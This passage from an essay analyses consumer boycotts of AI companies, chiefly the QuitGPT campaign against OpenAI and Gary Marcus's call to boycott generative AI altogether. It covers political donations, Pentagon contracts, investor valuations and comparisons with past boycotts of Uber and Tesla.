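QuitGPT's organisers want other companies to see what happened to OpenAI and keep away from Trump. So far, what customers and the Pentagon have mostly done is switch suppliers. Some subscribers went from ChatGPT to Claude, while the Pentagon tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If that continues, one company could sell to people who dislike military AI and another to the military, and both could prosper without changing what they do.

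OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is the best evidence that competition can do more than this. Anthropic had refused to allow domestic surveillance, and customers could switch to Anthropic, so OpenAI had a reason to add a clearer ban of its own. The ban improved the terms on which the military uses AI, at least on paper. But the Pentagon was willing to accept this change, and there is no sign of a similar one on autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more.

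Customers who move to Claude are moving to a company that is also involved in politics. Anthropic gave $20 million this year to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and is tied to three super PACs: one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan one, Public First PAC. In the second quarter, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC, which spent heavily to support Alex Bores. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep backing political groups.

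Anthropic's $20 million political contribution came from the company itself, unlike the Brockmans' personal giving. It equals about 0.12% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, or two and a half cents from each $20 subscription. Choosing Claude is partly a buycott for customers who want stricter AI laws and may be glad to pay that, but those who want technology companies to stop funding elections have less reason to switch. QuitGPT's demand that executives stop giving to "Big Tech SuperPACs" would arguably apply to Amodei too.

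Anthropic also worked willingly for the military before the dispute, and Amodei had publicly praised Trump's plan for AI. The company objected to two uses of its models, not to military use in general. A pacifist who cancelled ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal and bought Claude may have misunderstood what Anthropic was refusing.

Google's record is at least as awkward for the campaign. The company gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. Court papers from September 2025 show that YouTube, which Google owns, agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit over its suspension of Trump's account, most of it for a new White House ballroom. YouTube was ending a court case, not making a donation, but the sum is almost as large as the donation that started QuitGPT, and the campaign still listed Gemini as an improvement on ChatGPT. The smaller chatbots it puts first, such as Confer and Lumo, avoid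 most of this problem, if people find them good enough to keep using.

### Marcus's boycott of every company

Gary Marcus wants people to boycott generative AI altogether, which would leave no rival to benefit. In an essay published in September, he argues that the companies have no serious plan for controlling what they build, and that the government is too close to them to make one. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity and worries more about catastrophes such as a pathogen designed with AI, a war started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, or an attack that destroys critical infrastructure.

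Marcus blames the technology as well as the companies. Large language models, which underlie all the main chatbots, work with probabilities, so they are often right but go wrong unpredictably. He contrasts them with search engines and route planners, which in his view have never unexpectedly hacked a website. He wants companies to stop building, or at least stop deploying, systems that nobody can trust to follow human values until they can make AI reliable. The boycott would end at that point.

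The proposal breaks Bregman's rule that a boycott should be narrow and easy, because it has many targets and people can't take part in ten seconds. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, so nobody can avoid it completely. Someone whose employer has put a model into the office software can't opt out without risking their job. Marcus also offers no substitute that does what a chatbot does.

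Marcus's condition for ending the boycott would be hard to apply because people disagree about how reliable an AI system has to be before anyone should trust it, whereas a campaigner can check whether Brockman has donated again. Each company would also have less reason to give way, because no single company could end the boycott. If one company met the standard and the others did not, its customers would presumably still be boycotting the rest.

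But a narrow boycott can't achieve some of what Marcus wants. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow the development of its most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort. If customers punished Anthropic alone for this, they would mostly help OpenAI and Google, which would continue developing theirs. Getting companies to do something that none of them will do alone takes pressure on all of them, or a law.

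Marcus would prefer a law. He calls a boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort" because he expects Congress to do nothing. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the United States should make a deal with China, which customers can't negotiate. His boycott makes most sense as a way for voters to show politicians how strongly they feel, but a petition or a march might do that with less sacrifice from the people taking part.

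There is no sign that many people followed his advice, and ChatGPT's audience grew quickly in the two months after his essay appeared. Bregman's rule would have predicted this, but a call from one critic without an organisation is a weak test of it. The Montgomery bus boycott was also demanding, but a whole community supported it.

### Closer to Uber or to Tesla

Like Uber, AI companies have individual users who can easily leave, and they depend heavily on employees who could work for a competitor. OpenAI resembles Uber the most because consumers provide much of its revenue, no single founder controls it, and it was expected to lose money in 2026, as Uber did in 2017. An executive who stops donating also gives up about as little as Kalanick did when he left Trump's council, since the company keeps its products and contracts.

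Investors in AI companies, like Tesla's, are paying for expected future earnings. OpenAI's valuation, about 42 times its revenue, makes sense only if buyers expect AI to earn far more in future than subscriptions do now. These investors may overlook a fall in subscribers, as Tesla's overlooked a fall in car sales, unless they take it as a sign that the company is losing to its rivals. Investors have also given these companies plenty of money to wait out a dispute. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, and OpenAI had raised $110 billion just before the Pentagon deal, so Bregman may be wrong to think that a company's losses make it easy to influence.

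In their dealings with the government, AI companies are also more like Musk than like Uber's Travis Kalanick. Kalanick risked a new president's goodwill, whereas an AI company that offends the administration can lose its military work, face export controls and have its business customers warned against dealing with it, as Anthropic did. Google is less exposed to a boycott than OpenAI or Anthropic, because advertising pays for its AI and its founders can outvote all other shareholders. If QuitGPT persuades people to replace ChatGPT with Gemini, it will move them to the company that a later boycott would affect least.
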